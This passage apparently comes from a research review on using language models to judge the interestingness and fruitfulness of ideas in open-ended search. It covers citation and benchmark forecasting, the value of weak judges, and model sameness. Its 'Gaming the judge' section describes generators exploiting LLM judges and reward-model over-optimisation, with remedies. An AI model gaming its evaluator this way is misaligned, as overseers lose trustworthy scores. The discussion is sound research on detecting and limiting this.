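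This shows how a model could do better than early opinion, but not that any model does. A model that calls Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper important may only be repeating the paper's reputation, which it couldn't do for a new idea. Later judgments also cover successes better than failures. So an experiment has to measure how well a model does before anyone tunes it on outcomes, because only that performance can come from pretraining. It also has to rule out that the model saw the outcomes in its training text.

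### What early attention gets wrong

Some findings attract a lot of attention and don't hold up. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations of 80 papers from three projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures were public. Only 12% of the later citations of failed findings that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read acknowledged the failure.

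Before the replications, researchers in each field bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they bet against had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they note that their data can't establish causation. They also assume that highly cited papers are interesting.

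These results weaken the reply to the objection. If 88% of later citations leave out the correction, most of the text a model could learn from still repeats the original claim. The experts' doubts showed up in betting prices but rarely in the literature. Measuring fruitfulness by following citations wouldn't help either, since it would rate the failed findings at least as highly as the sound ones. Papers that cited a failed finding received 25.6 citations each on average, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited a sound one, and the difference is not significant. The sample is small and covers only experiments on people, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

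Early attention also passes over work that later matters. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied about 660,000 papers published in 2001. They treated a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields:

novelty = Σ (1 − cos(i, j)), summed over the new pairs

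Here cos(i, j) is high if journals i and j tend to appear in reference lists with the same other journals. One paper with a very high score reported how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts in cells. It cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 pairs they form were new. The finding led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field "highly novel" and compared them with papers that had no new pairs, allowing for differences in field, number of references and number of authors. Over 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field, which raises a chance of 1% to about 1.6%. But when the researchers counted less than three years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than the others to reach the top 1%. In citations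 from their own fields, they were behind for seven years and never got clearly ahead. Their advantage came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher.

The people who neglected these papers weren't simply wrong, because highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited 10%. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years, so the measure includes a little hindsight, though they report that their main results hold when they change the measure. They also cite some direct evidence about forecasting, a field experiment at an American medical school in which Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers systematically gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

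The most extreme cases take much longer than 15 years. Ke and colleagues found that many of their sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson took over a century. The usual models of how papers gather citations can't produce such histories, because in those models a paper that starts slowly never catches up. Papers by famous authors can be delayed too, as the 1935 paper shows. In physics, the most delayed papers belong to a few topics with very similar citation histories, which suggests that whole topics can be premature.

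Still, papers that gain recognition late are exceptions. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) reports that well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years. Early attention is probably a decent guide to how an ordinary paper will do, but a poor one for some of the most important papers.

Even late recognition depends on whose use of the work counts. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated Ke and colleagues' score for late recognition twice for each of about 850,000 papers, once from citations in later papers and once from citations in patents. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09, so scientists may have noticed a paper that inventors overlooked for decades.

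### Training a judge on citations

It can take 50 years to see whether an idea was fruitful, so researchers use substitutes they can measure sooner, most commonly citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers would be cited more, using 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024.

Each training pair consisted of two papers from the same narrow subject and about the same time, with the more cited one marked as the winner. Their citation counts had to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 10 citations could be paired with one that had 2, but a paper with 40 could not be paired with one that had 30. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

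The model received the title, abstract and date of both papers, wrote out its reasoning, and answered A or B. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training made the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In one test case, the tuned model compared a new algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training examples, published a week apart. It correctly chose the algorithm, arguing that optimisation methods stay useful for longer than data pipelines, which change often. Several of the algorithm's inventors had also worked on the Qwen models, and their standing may also have drawn citations to the paper.

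The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps in citations, of at least 32 and at least half the higher count. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, as Trehan and Chopra did, but counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing scores 25%. A model with firm but arbitrary preferences scores 50%, so 50% is the fairer baseline for a model whose answers seldom change with the order.

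The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen3-30B, the best of the eight models they tuned.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of the same kind as in training | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Physics papers, after tuning only on computer science | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
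| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The third row is the most informative about pretraining. Alibaba released the model in that row at the end of July 2025, so its training text can't have included papers from that autumn or anything written about them. Without being tuned to predict citations, it picked the more cited paper in 69.6% of 194 pairs. Training on ordinary text therefore teaches a model something about which research will attract citations, beyond any memory of which papers did. The score also rose steeply with model size among the untuned Qwen2.5 models, from 28.0% with 3 billion parameters to 50.2% with 7 billion and 63.5% with 32 billion.

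GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without tuning, nearly as high as the tuned Qwen3-30B. But the test papers had been out for some time, and GPT-5.4 may have learned from its training text how they had fared. Tong and colleagues report no score for it on the 2025 papers, so it is unclear how much of this result is foresight.

Tuning taught the two Qwen3 models more than how to recognise prominent laboratories or fashionable subjects. It improved them by 8 to 12 points on two sets of pairs that the researchers built to control for these cues. In the first set, of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same subjects. In the second, of 245 pairs, the two papers had very similar topics according to an embedding model.

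Part of what the models learned carries over to new fields. A model tuned only on computer science improved by 6.5 points on physics, while one whose training pairs included physics improved by 16.8. The gain on biology preprints was about 9 more correct answers out of 160, which could be chance.

The test on papers from 2025 rules out hindsight but measures only quick success. Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, between 7 and 18 months after the papers appeared. In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel papers are at a disadvantage at that age and don't overtake the others until their fourth year. A test on older papers can measure lasting success, but the model may have learned from its training text how those papers fared. A model trained only on text from before some past date, such as 1995, could judge the papers of the following year, which would avoid both problems.

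The last two rows of the table have two possible explanations. The model learned from citations, and it also got better at predicting reviewers' scores and attention in the news and on social media. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of general scientific judgement. But the model may have learned mainly to recognise how appealing a paper looks to its first readers, which partly affects early citations, reviewers' scores and online attention. The findings in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study that failed to replicate also looked appealing. Testing whether the tuned model can predict which findings later replicated would help to separate the two explanations.

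It is also unclear whether experts are drawn to what people will cite. The scientists in Gu and Krenn's study were, if anything, slightly less interested in ideas from concept pairs with high predicted citations.

Tong and colleagues also used a tuned judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model and its untuned version each proposed a follow-up to each of 200 published papers. A panel of three language models, asked which idea would be cited more, chose the trained model's in 81.5% of cases. When the judge used in training was untuned, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on citation data. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, as the researchers acknowledge. The result shows that models can learn to write proposals that other models expect to be cited more.

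### Forecasting which idea will work

Experimental results are a more objective measure of an idea's success than citations, and researchers have them as soon as they run the experiment. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected results from Papers with Code, a website that ranked machine-learning methods by their scores on standard benchmarks. A language model summarised the idea behind each method, leaving out its name and results. The researchers then formed 11,488 pairs of ideas that had competed on the same benchmark and asked models which idea in each pair had scored higher.

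Here too, an answer counted as correct only if the model was right in both orders. The table gives the percentage correct for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after tuning on about 10,600 pairs, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 without tuning.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs, mostly on language benchmarks | 25.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| 705 pairs from other fields, 2024 onwards | 12.6 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
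| The 52 of those pairs from 2025 onwards | 17.3 | 53.9 | 48.1 |

In the first row, a small model tuned for the task clearly beat a much larger untuned one. The untuned Qwen model did no better than random guessing. GPT-5 did much better, but most of the methods were older than its training cutoff of September 2024, so it could have read about them. Mule and colleagues think memory is an unlikely explanation, because a model would have to remember how particular pairs of methods ranked on hundreds of benchmarks. Models probably hadn't memorised whole leaderboards, but GPT-5 could still have learned that one family of methods had replaced another.

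The results in the second row are much less encouraging for both models. A variant of the small model that writes out its reasoning scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These scores are well above random guessing but no higher than the 50% that a model with firm, arbitrary preferences would get. On the main test, the tuned models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. If they were as consistent on this set, the best variant was right in both orders for 49% of pairs and wrong in both for at least 36%. It would then have been right in at most 58% of the pairs where its answer didn't depend on the order. That would show some ability, but not much. The 52 pairs from 2025 are too few to add anything.

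Part of what the small model learned on the main test was that newer methods tend to win. It was right in 84.9% of pairs where the newer idea had scored higher, 69.7% where the older one had, and 65.4% where both ideas were from the same year. One variant came to justify its choices by saying that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. The 65.4% is the most relevant of these figures for a search, which has to choose among ideas that are all available now.

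In 2025, Wen and colleagues built a similar test with 1,750 pairs from various fields, where a majority of benchmarks decided the winner of each pair. Mule and colleagues report that their best small model scored 67.5% on this test, while GPT-4.1, which was untuned but could search for related papers, scored 51.4%. The untuned Qwen model scored 20.1%, below random guessing. Mule and colleagues did not include the version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had tuned for the task.

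One untuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 46.3% of the pairs right on the citation test but only 30.0% on the benchmark test. This is what the objection predicts, though it is weak evidence because the two sets of pairs may not be equally difficult. Pretraining seems to teach a small model more about what people will pay attention to than about what will work.

The other way to test whether models can judge ideas is to carry out the ideas they propose. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), which compares the outcomes of ideas from language models and from people. Mule and colleagues cite it, along with work by Zhu and colleagues, for the finding that models' ideas often bring no real improvement when tried. An earlier study by Si and colleagues involved more than 100 researchers in language processing. According to Tong and colleagues, it found that models can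 produce novel ideas but struggle to tell promising directions from superficially new ones.

This fits the expert review in *IdeaTaste*, whose reviewers expected models' proposals to succeed less often than published papers. But a good idea can also fail because of poor implementation, as the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, suggests.

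Success in an experiment isn't the same as fruitfulness either. A method may gain half a point on a benchmark and lead to nothing, or lose at first and then be improved by others for a decade. An idea that opens a new subject may have no benchmark to test it on. AM's work on numbers with many divisors would have lost to primes on any test Lenat had thought of setting. A model that could forecast benchmark results perfectly would be very useful for improving known methods, but it would help little in choosing which question to ask next.

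### What a weak judge is worth

A judge can be quite bad at predicting fruitfulness and still help a search. How much it helps depends on how many candidates there are, how many the search can try, and how value is distributed among them.

Suppose that interest and fruitfulness are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. This value is only an illustration, since none of the studies above measured the correlation. A judge who always picked the more interesting of two random ideas would then pick the more fruitful one about 60% of the time.

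The search takes the share α of candidates that the judge rates highest, here the top 1%, or 0.01. The cutoff z for the top 1% of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the height of the curve at that point, φ(z), is 0.0267. The average rating of the chosen ideas is φ(z)/α = 2.67. Their average fruitfulness is lower by the factor ρ:

gain = ρ × φ(z) / α = 0.3 × 0.0267 / 0.01 ≈ 0.80

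A perfect judge, with ρ = 1, would gain 2.67, so the weak judge gets 30% of the possible gain, or about 0.80. Trying three random ideas and keeping the best would do slightly better, with an expected gain of 0.85. The weak judge therefore replaces nearly three trials with one. If a trial takes a year and a rating takes a second, that saves almost two years of trials.

Suppose a search has 10,000 candidate tasks and can try 100. If the weak judge picked them, five or six would be among the 100 most fruitful in the pool, compared with about one if they were picked at random. This is enough for an agent in a simulated world, where each attempt uses few resources, many modest stepping stones add up, and the search can build on the ones that turn out to help. It is also enough to remove hopeless tasks.

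It is not enough when a few successes are worth more than everything else combined. A normal distribution has no such successes, but research plausibly does. If the correlation stays the same but the value of an idea is e^(2f), where f is its fruitfulness on the old scale, then an idea one standard deviation above average is worth about 7 times as much as an average one, and an idea three standard deviations above is worth about 400 times as much. The best 1% of ideas then hold 37% of the total value.

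A perfect judge would choose exactly those ideas, which are worth 37 times the mean on average, while the weak judge's choices would average only 4.2 times the mean. The weak judge's gain over a random choice is about 9% of the perfect judge's gain, compared with 30% before, and the 9,900 ideas it rejects hold about 96% of the value. It is still much better than chance, but it misses nearly all the biggest successes, which in this case are most of what a search is meant to find. With a narrower spread of values, e^f, it would get about 14% of the possible gain.

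Even this calculation may be too generous, because it assumes that the judge is as accurate at the top of the range as elsewhere. The highly novel papers that Wang and colleagues studied were more likely than others both to be very highly cited and to be ignored. Suppose one idea is certain to be worth 1, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. The second is worth 2 on average, but a reviewer who asks whether an idea will probably work will always prefer the first, which turns out better 99 times in 100. If reviewers tend to mark down ideas like the second, as the medical school experiment suggests, their ratings could correlate fairly well with fruitfulness overall and still be least accurate for the ideas with the most potential.

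The tests of language models can't show whether the models share this weakness. Tong and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both score a model by the share of pairs it gets right, weighting every pair equally. Overlooking a paper with 5,000 citations lowers the score no more than overlooking one with 50, so a model could score above 80% and still miss most of the papers that mattered most.

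## What happens over a long search: ageing standards, gaming and sameness

Nearly all the tests so far used a model's verdict once. Researchers asked a model to rate an idea or choose between two, then compared its answer with people's answers or with later events. An open-ended search relies on such verdicts thousands of times, and each one influences which candidates come next, so a small fault can grow. Nobody seems to have followed such a search for long enough to see this happen. OMNI's two games had fixed lists of tasks, and the OMNI-EPIC run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail produced only 23 tasks. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from other systems in which a language model judges what another model produces.

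### Standards that go out of date

What interests people changes as discoveries accumulate. According to Davis, a claim that overturns an assumption excites its audience until they accept it and it becomes the new assumption. Discoveries can also make old work interesting. Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphitic oxide attracted little notice for decades. In 2004 physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted the oxide because they could turn it into something close to graphene.

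A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed after training ends. OMNI makes up for part of this by listing in the prompt the tasks that the agent already does well, but the list doesn't directly change what the judge treats as worthwhile. Suppose a judge trained on text up to 2003 had graphene in its archive. It would easily reject "isolate graphene" as a repeat. To see that the 1958 recipe had become valuable, it would have to work out from its knowledge of chemistry that the oxide could lead to graphene. A strong model might manage that, but the archive would supply only the starting fact.

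The archive also grows too large to fit in the prompt. OMNI-EPIC already gives its judge only the ten tasks most similar to the new one. These are enough to detect a repeat, but not to detect that the search has neglected a whole area.

An agent can also run out of tasks that a standard counts as interesting. The BabyAI prompt defined recombinations of learned tasks as not interesting, which is a good rule for a beginner. But once an agent had mastered the four single instructions, the judge would label all 1,360 remaining tasks boring. OMNI has a partial safeguard, because it reduces the weight of boring tasks instead of removing them. If the agent stopped making progress on the interesting tasks, it would practise the boring ones. The S-shaped function in the full method weakens this safeguard, since it leaves mastered tasks some weight. No agent in the experiments got far enough to test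 this.

A developer can also replace the judge with a newer model, whose training data will cover recent discoveries in the outside world. That data won't include the search's own findings unless somebody published them.

The human standard is also hard to measure. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers from six scientific departments gave 7,938 ratings in two waves. Each participant rated the same control idea repeatedly, alongside ideas from a model. The reliability of their repeated overall quality ratings was only 0.59 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their ratings exactly. Some of this instability is probably due to mood or carelessness, and averaging several ratings from each person would reduce it. But if their standards had really changed, averaging would only mix old standards with new ones.

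### Cases that no text describes

The fourth premise of the argument for pretraining is that the model's judgement carries over to cases that no text describes. Early in a search, most candidates resemble things people have written about, but a successful search eventually produces candidates that don't.

Only part of a language model's judgement of what is interesting should carry over to an invented world. Suppose an agent in such a world has learned to collect two pieces of a substance called blick. A language model that has never read about blick can still tell from the form of the task that collecting three is nearly a repeat. But it would need results from inside the world to tell whether blick is like iron, which makes a dozen tools possible, or like a flower that makes none possible.

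This difference does not show up in Crafter because the game is a simplified Minecraft, and people have written a great deal about what wood and iron are good for in Minecraft. Renaming every object and rearranging which materials lead to which tools would be an easy way to test how much the judge depends on that writing.

The evidence from real research is mixed. An untuned Qwen model did fairly well at picking the more cited of two papers that appeared after its release, so some judgement carries over to new papers in established fields. But those papers were new examples of familiar kinds of work. In the mathematics study, models were much worse at predicting people's interest in problems that other models had written. OMNI's judge wrongly dismissed the synonymous tasks until the researchers described the agent to it.

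### Gaming the judge

Zhang and colleagues quote Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it with a simple model in which the measure M is the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, candidates with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. If very large errors are more common than very high merit, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse candidate. Similarly, a bathroom scale reading of 90 kilograms instead of 80 probably means a heavier person, but a reading of 600 means the scale is broken.

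A long search is dangerous because it examines enough candidates to find the rare large errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example that works well for tasks. Suppose a generator produces three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Share of proposals | True worth | Excitement of the description | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
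| Ordinary | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor but exciting | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The judge's score is 60% true worth and 40% the excitement of the description, which is irrelevant. Across typical proposals the judge is useful, since it ranks good tasks above ordinary ones. Now let the search draw several proposals and keep the one with the highest score. The averages work out as follows:

| Proposals to choose from | Judge's score for the winner | True worth of the winner |
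|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With five proposals, the judge helps. With twenty, the search does slightly worse than picking a proposal at random, and with a hundred it nearly always picks the poor but exciting task. The judge's score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would think the search was improving.

OMNI's experiments put little of this pressure on the judge, because the agent earned its reward for completing tasks and the judge only sorted a list that the agent couldn't change. But Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to show faults once a system optimises against it. They give the example of a developer tuning a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting. Eventually, the judge's approval might no longer indicate that a task is interesting.

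Chatbot training is a well-known precedent, since the chatbot learns to raise the score that a reward model gives its answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that too much optimisation against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the score from a stronger reward model that stands in for the truth.

Language-model judges of research ideas have faults that a generator could exploit. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts and two models judged which were less obvious, research questions written by a model or reference questions. Both experts preferred the reference questions, while the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured the generated ones. Over 50 samples, the experts agreed with each other 54% of the time and the models agreed with each other 62% of the time, but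 experts and models agreed only 30% to 40% of the time. This gap between experts and models is large, though the sample is small.

The same researchers noticed that the judges gave high novelty scores to narrow questions that stuck closely to their source papers. When a revised prompt made the questions less narrow, the scores fell. Tuning the generator to raise its novelty score would therefore push it back towards narrow questions.

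*HindSight* (2026) found nearly the opposite bias: its judges favoured ambitious, broadly stated ideas. The ideas they scored as more novel were less likely to match later published research. Matching published work is a conventional standard, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the unmatched ideas may have been good. But if some judges favour narrow ideas and others favour grand framing, a developer can't know in advance which bias a generator will exploit.

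In *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026), a program sent research ideas back for revision, along with the judge's criticisms, if they scored below 4 out of 5 for novelty. In each of two versions of the system, most of the 30 ideas passed the first time. After a second round, the two revised ideas in one version averaged 5.0 and the four in the other averaged 4.75. The ideas may have become more novel, or the program may only have used the criticisms to match what the judge rewards. People would have to rate the ideas before and after revision to settle this.

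Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a system optimises against a language-model judge of interestingness and people then rate the results. Tong and colleagues came close when they trained a model to propose ideas that a judge model predicted would be cited, but they used other language models, rather than people, for the final scoring.

A model judge can still agree with people after optimisation. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained a small Google model with a reward altered to be harder to game. GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers in 68.5% of 200 comparisons, and two of the researchers preferred them in 70.0% and 71.5%. The reward did not come from GPT-5-nano, so training could not directly exploit that judge's faults. A developer could similarly keep one judge out of the search and use it only to check the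 results.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of revising a judge for a system of self-improving agents. Changing the content of the judge's marking rules brought no progress in rounds two to five, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output. The paper recommends having a program run fixed checks and reject any candidate that fails one, even if the judge approves it.

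### Open-Endedness with Human Feedback

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with new human ratings. They call this Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Both methods suit qualities that are hard to measure but easy to recognise, such as whether a simulated robot has done a backflip.

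The developer would start from a pretrained model, which already captures something of what people find interesting. The search would use this model as its judge, people would rate some of its verdicts, and the developer would tune the judge on their ratings. These steps would repeat as often as necessary. The ratings could also give the judge information it lacked about some skills.

Nobody seems to have published a system under that name, but the closest systems each include part of it. Tong and colleagues tuned judges on citations, which record past choices rather than responses to what a search has just produced. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* describes adapting an idea-generating system to a first wave of human ratings and then using it to select new ideas, which amounts to one round of the proposed loop.

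The chatbot precedent suggests that one round of ratings won't be enough, because Gao and colleagues over-optimised a reward model that was itself learned from human ratings. Each new set of ratings would repair the faults that the search had exposed, but further optimisation would then expose others. It is unclear how often people would have to rate verdicts, or whether the cost would stay manageable.

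### Sameness

A search can also narrow without any gaming. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, collected 50 answers per question from each model, and measured how similar the answers were with the same cosine measure that OMNI-EPIC uses for tasks. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

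These numbers look more extreme than they are because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and a style. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the more than 70 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the ideas were sorted. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all their pairs scored above 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. So some excess similarity remains, but a large part of the effect comes from answering the same question.

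Unlike those two studies, Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) includes a usable set of human answers. They gave 102 people and seven models from different companies three standard creativity tests. In one, participants list unusual uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. They measured variety as 1 minus the similarity between two participants' answers, averaged across pairs, so a higher number means the group's answers differ more.

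| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, scoring 0.711 on the first test against 0.696 for people. But they differed less from one another than people did, and the gap remained when the researchers compared only one-word answers, which removes most differences in style. Five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from unrelated companies, with a variety of 0.441 against 0.445. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible, with a promise of $200 for the top score, raised their variety to 0.576, still well below people's. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it slightly, to 0.492.

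*IDEAFix* (2026) found the same pattern in proposed solutions to design problems. Certain prompts made individual ideas rarer, but models from different companies still proposed similar solutions, mostly involving digital technology. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by rewording the request, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

The companies train their models on much of the same material. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgements, lists overlapping collections of web text, similar training objectives and similar post-training among the likely causes of sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced some of the sameness to pretraining. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed a plain sentence about time with varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put a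 cheerful assistant's opening words before the same sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. A developer who uses a base model as a judge to avoid the effects of post-training could therefore bring back the sameness through the wording of the prompt.

These studies measured what models write, but a model's verdicts as a judge could be more varied than its prose. The 62% agreement between two model judges on obviousness is one of the few direct measurements of verdicts, and with 50 samples it isn't reliably higher than the 54% agreement between experts.

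A slight shared preference can narrow a search when it acts repeatedly. Suppose a search has two equally good directions, A and B, with half its candidates in each. The judge accepts 55% of the candidates in A and 45% of those in B, and no single verdict is a mistake. If new candidates are variations on the accepted ones, each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 55/45, or about 1.22. After 10 rounds, A makes up 88% of the candidates, and after 20 rounds 98%. A judge that sees the archive will accept fewer candidates from A as A fills up, but only if it recognises that they resemble what the archive already contains.

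A group of people would disagree about whether A or B is better, and some would carry on with B. If many searches use judges that all prefer A, B may disappear from all of them.

The narrowing could also carry over into later models. If models prefer certain topics and people publish what the models write, those topics become more common in the text that later models train on. A later model can't easily tell whether a topic is common because people find it interesting or because earlier models preferred it. Fortier and colleagues cite research showing that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original distribution, and a search for neglected ideas needs rare tastes most. The loss may be avoidable. In their paper's title, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) propose breaking the cycle by accumulating real data alongside synthetic data. Nobody seems to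 have measured whether this loop has already changed models' sense of what is interesting.

### Comparing the remedies

No study compares the available remedies in one search, so the entries in this table are inferences from separate experiments.

| Remedy | Outdated standards | Gaming | Sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used only as a filter | No help | Strong help | Some help |
| Several models pooled | Little help | Helps if their faults differ | Little help so far |
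| Fresh human ratings | Most direct help | Helps until the search finds new faults | Helps if the raters differ |
| Results of experiments | Help with what works | Strong help | Doubtful |

The numerical example shows why a filter is safer than a ranking. Suppose the search accepts any task that scores at least 0.6 and picks among the accepted tasks at random. It will accept all the good tasks and the few poor but exciting ones, with an average true worth of 0.88. That average stays the same whether the search considers twenty proposals or a million, because an exciting description can help a task pass but gives it no further advantage. A generator trained to pass the filter could still shift the mixture toward poor tasks if those were easier to produce. A filter also has to reject something to be useful, and OMNI-EPIC's second judge rejected only one task in 23.

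Pooling models works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an unusual idea appeals to one judge in ten, and a single approval is enough to keep it. The idea survives about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten independent judges, but only 10% of the time with ten identical ones. Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that using models from different companies adds little variety, and Jiang and colleagues warn about this too. But a well-chosen mixture did match the spread of people's ratings in the mathematics study, so the developer has to measure how much her models disagree. She should also avoid averaging their scores, which would reject the unusual idea even if the judges were independent.

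Only fresh human ratings can track a real change in what people care about, but they are expensive and noisy. If the variation in the drift study were pure noise, asking each person twice would raise the lowest reliability from 0.59 to about 0.74 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Developers also need to check that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected crowdworkers' answers to three prompts in a small pilot, but discarded the data because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

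It may also take repeated examples to teach a judge something that pretraining didn't. Fortier and colleagues put one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich into a tuning set of about a thousand examples, and the tuned model still compared time to a river. A single example with a familiar metaphor had a strong effect. They conclude that tuning amplifies existing preferences and doesn't introduce new ones, but in a further test the model learned an implausible metaphor from only five to seven copies. That result is for one metaphor in one small model.

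Experimental results are much harder to game, because an exciting description can't make an agent succeed at a task. OMNI already uses this kind of feedback by measuring learning progress. In a simulated world, a search could also record which learned tasks later helped with others. In research, experiments cost more and often show only whether an idea works in the short term.

Experiments don't necessarily keep a search varied either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an automated system took 40 research ideas, revised each one repeatedly, ran experiments on it and wrote a report. Ideas that began on other subjects drifted towards the familiar theme of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The study's language-model judge matched the consensus of ten expert raters more closely than a typical expert did, so reasonable verdicts and real experiments did not prevent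 the drift. Language models ran the whole research process, and they probably interpreted each result in terms of the subject most familiar to them.
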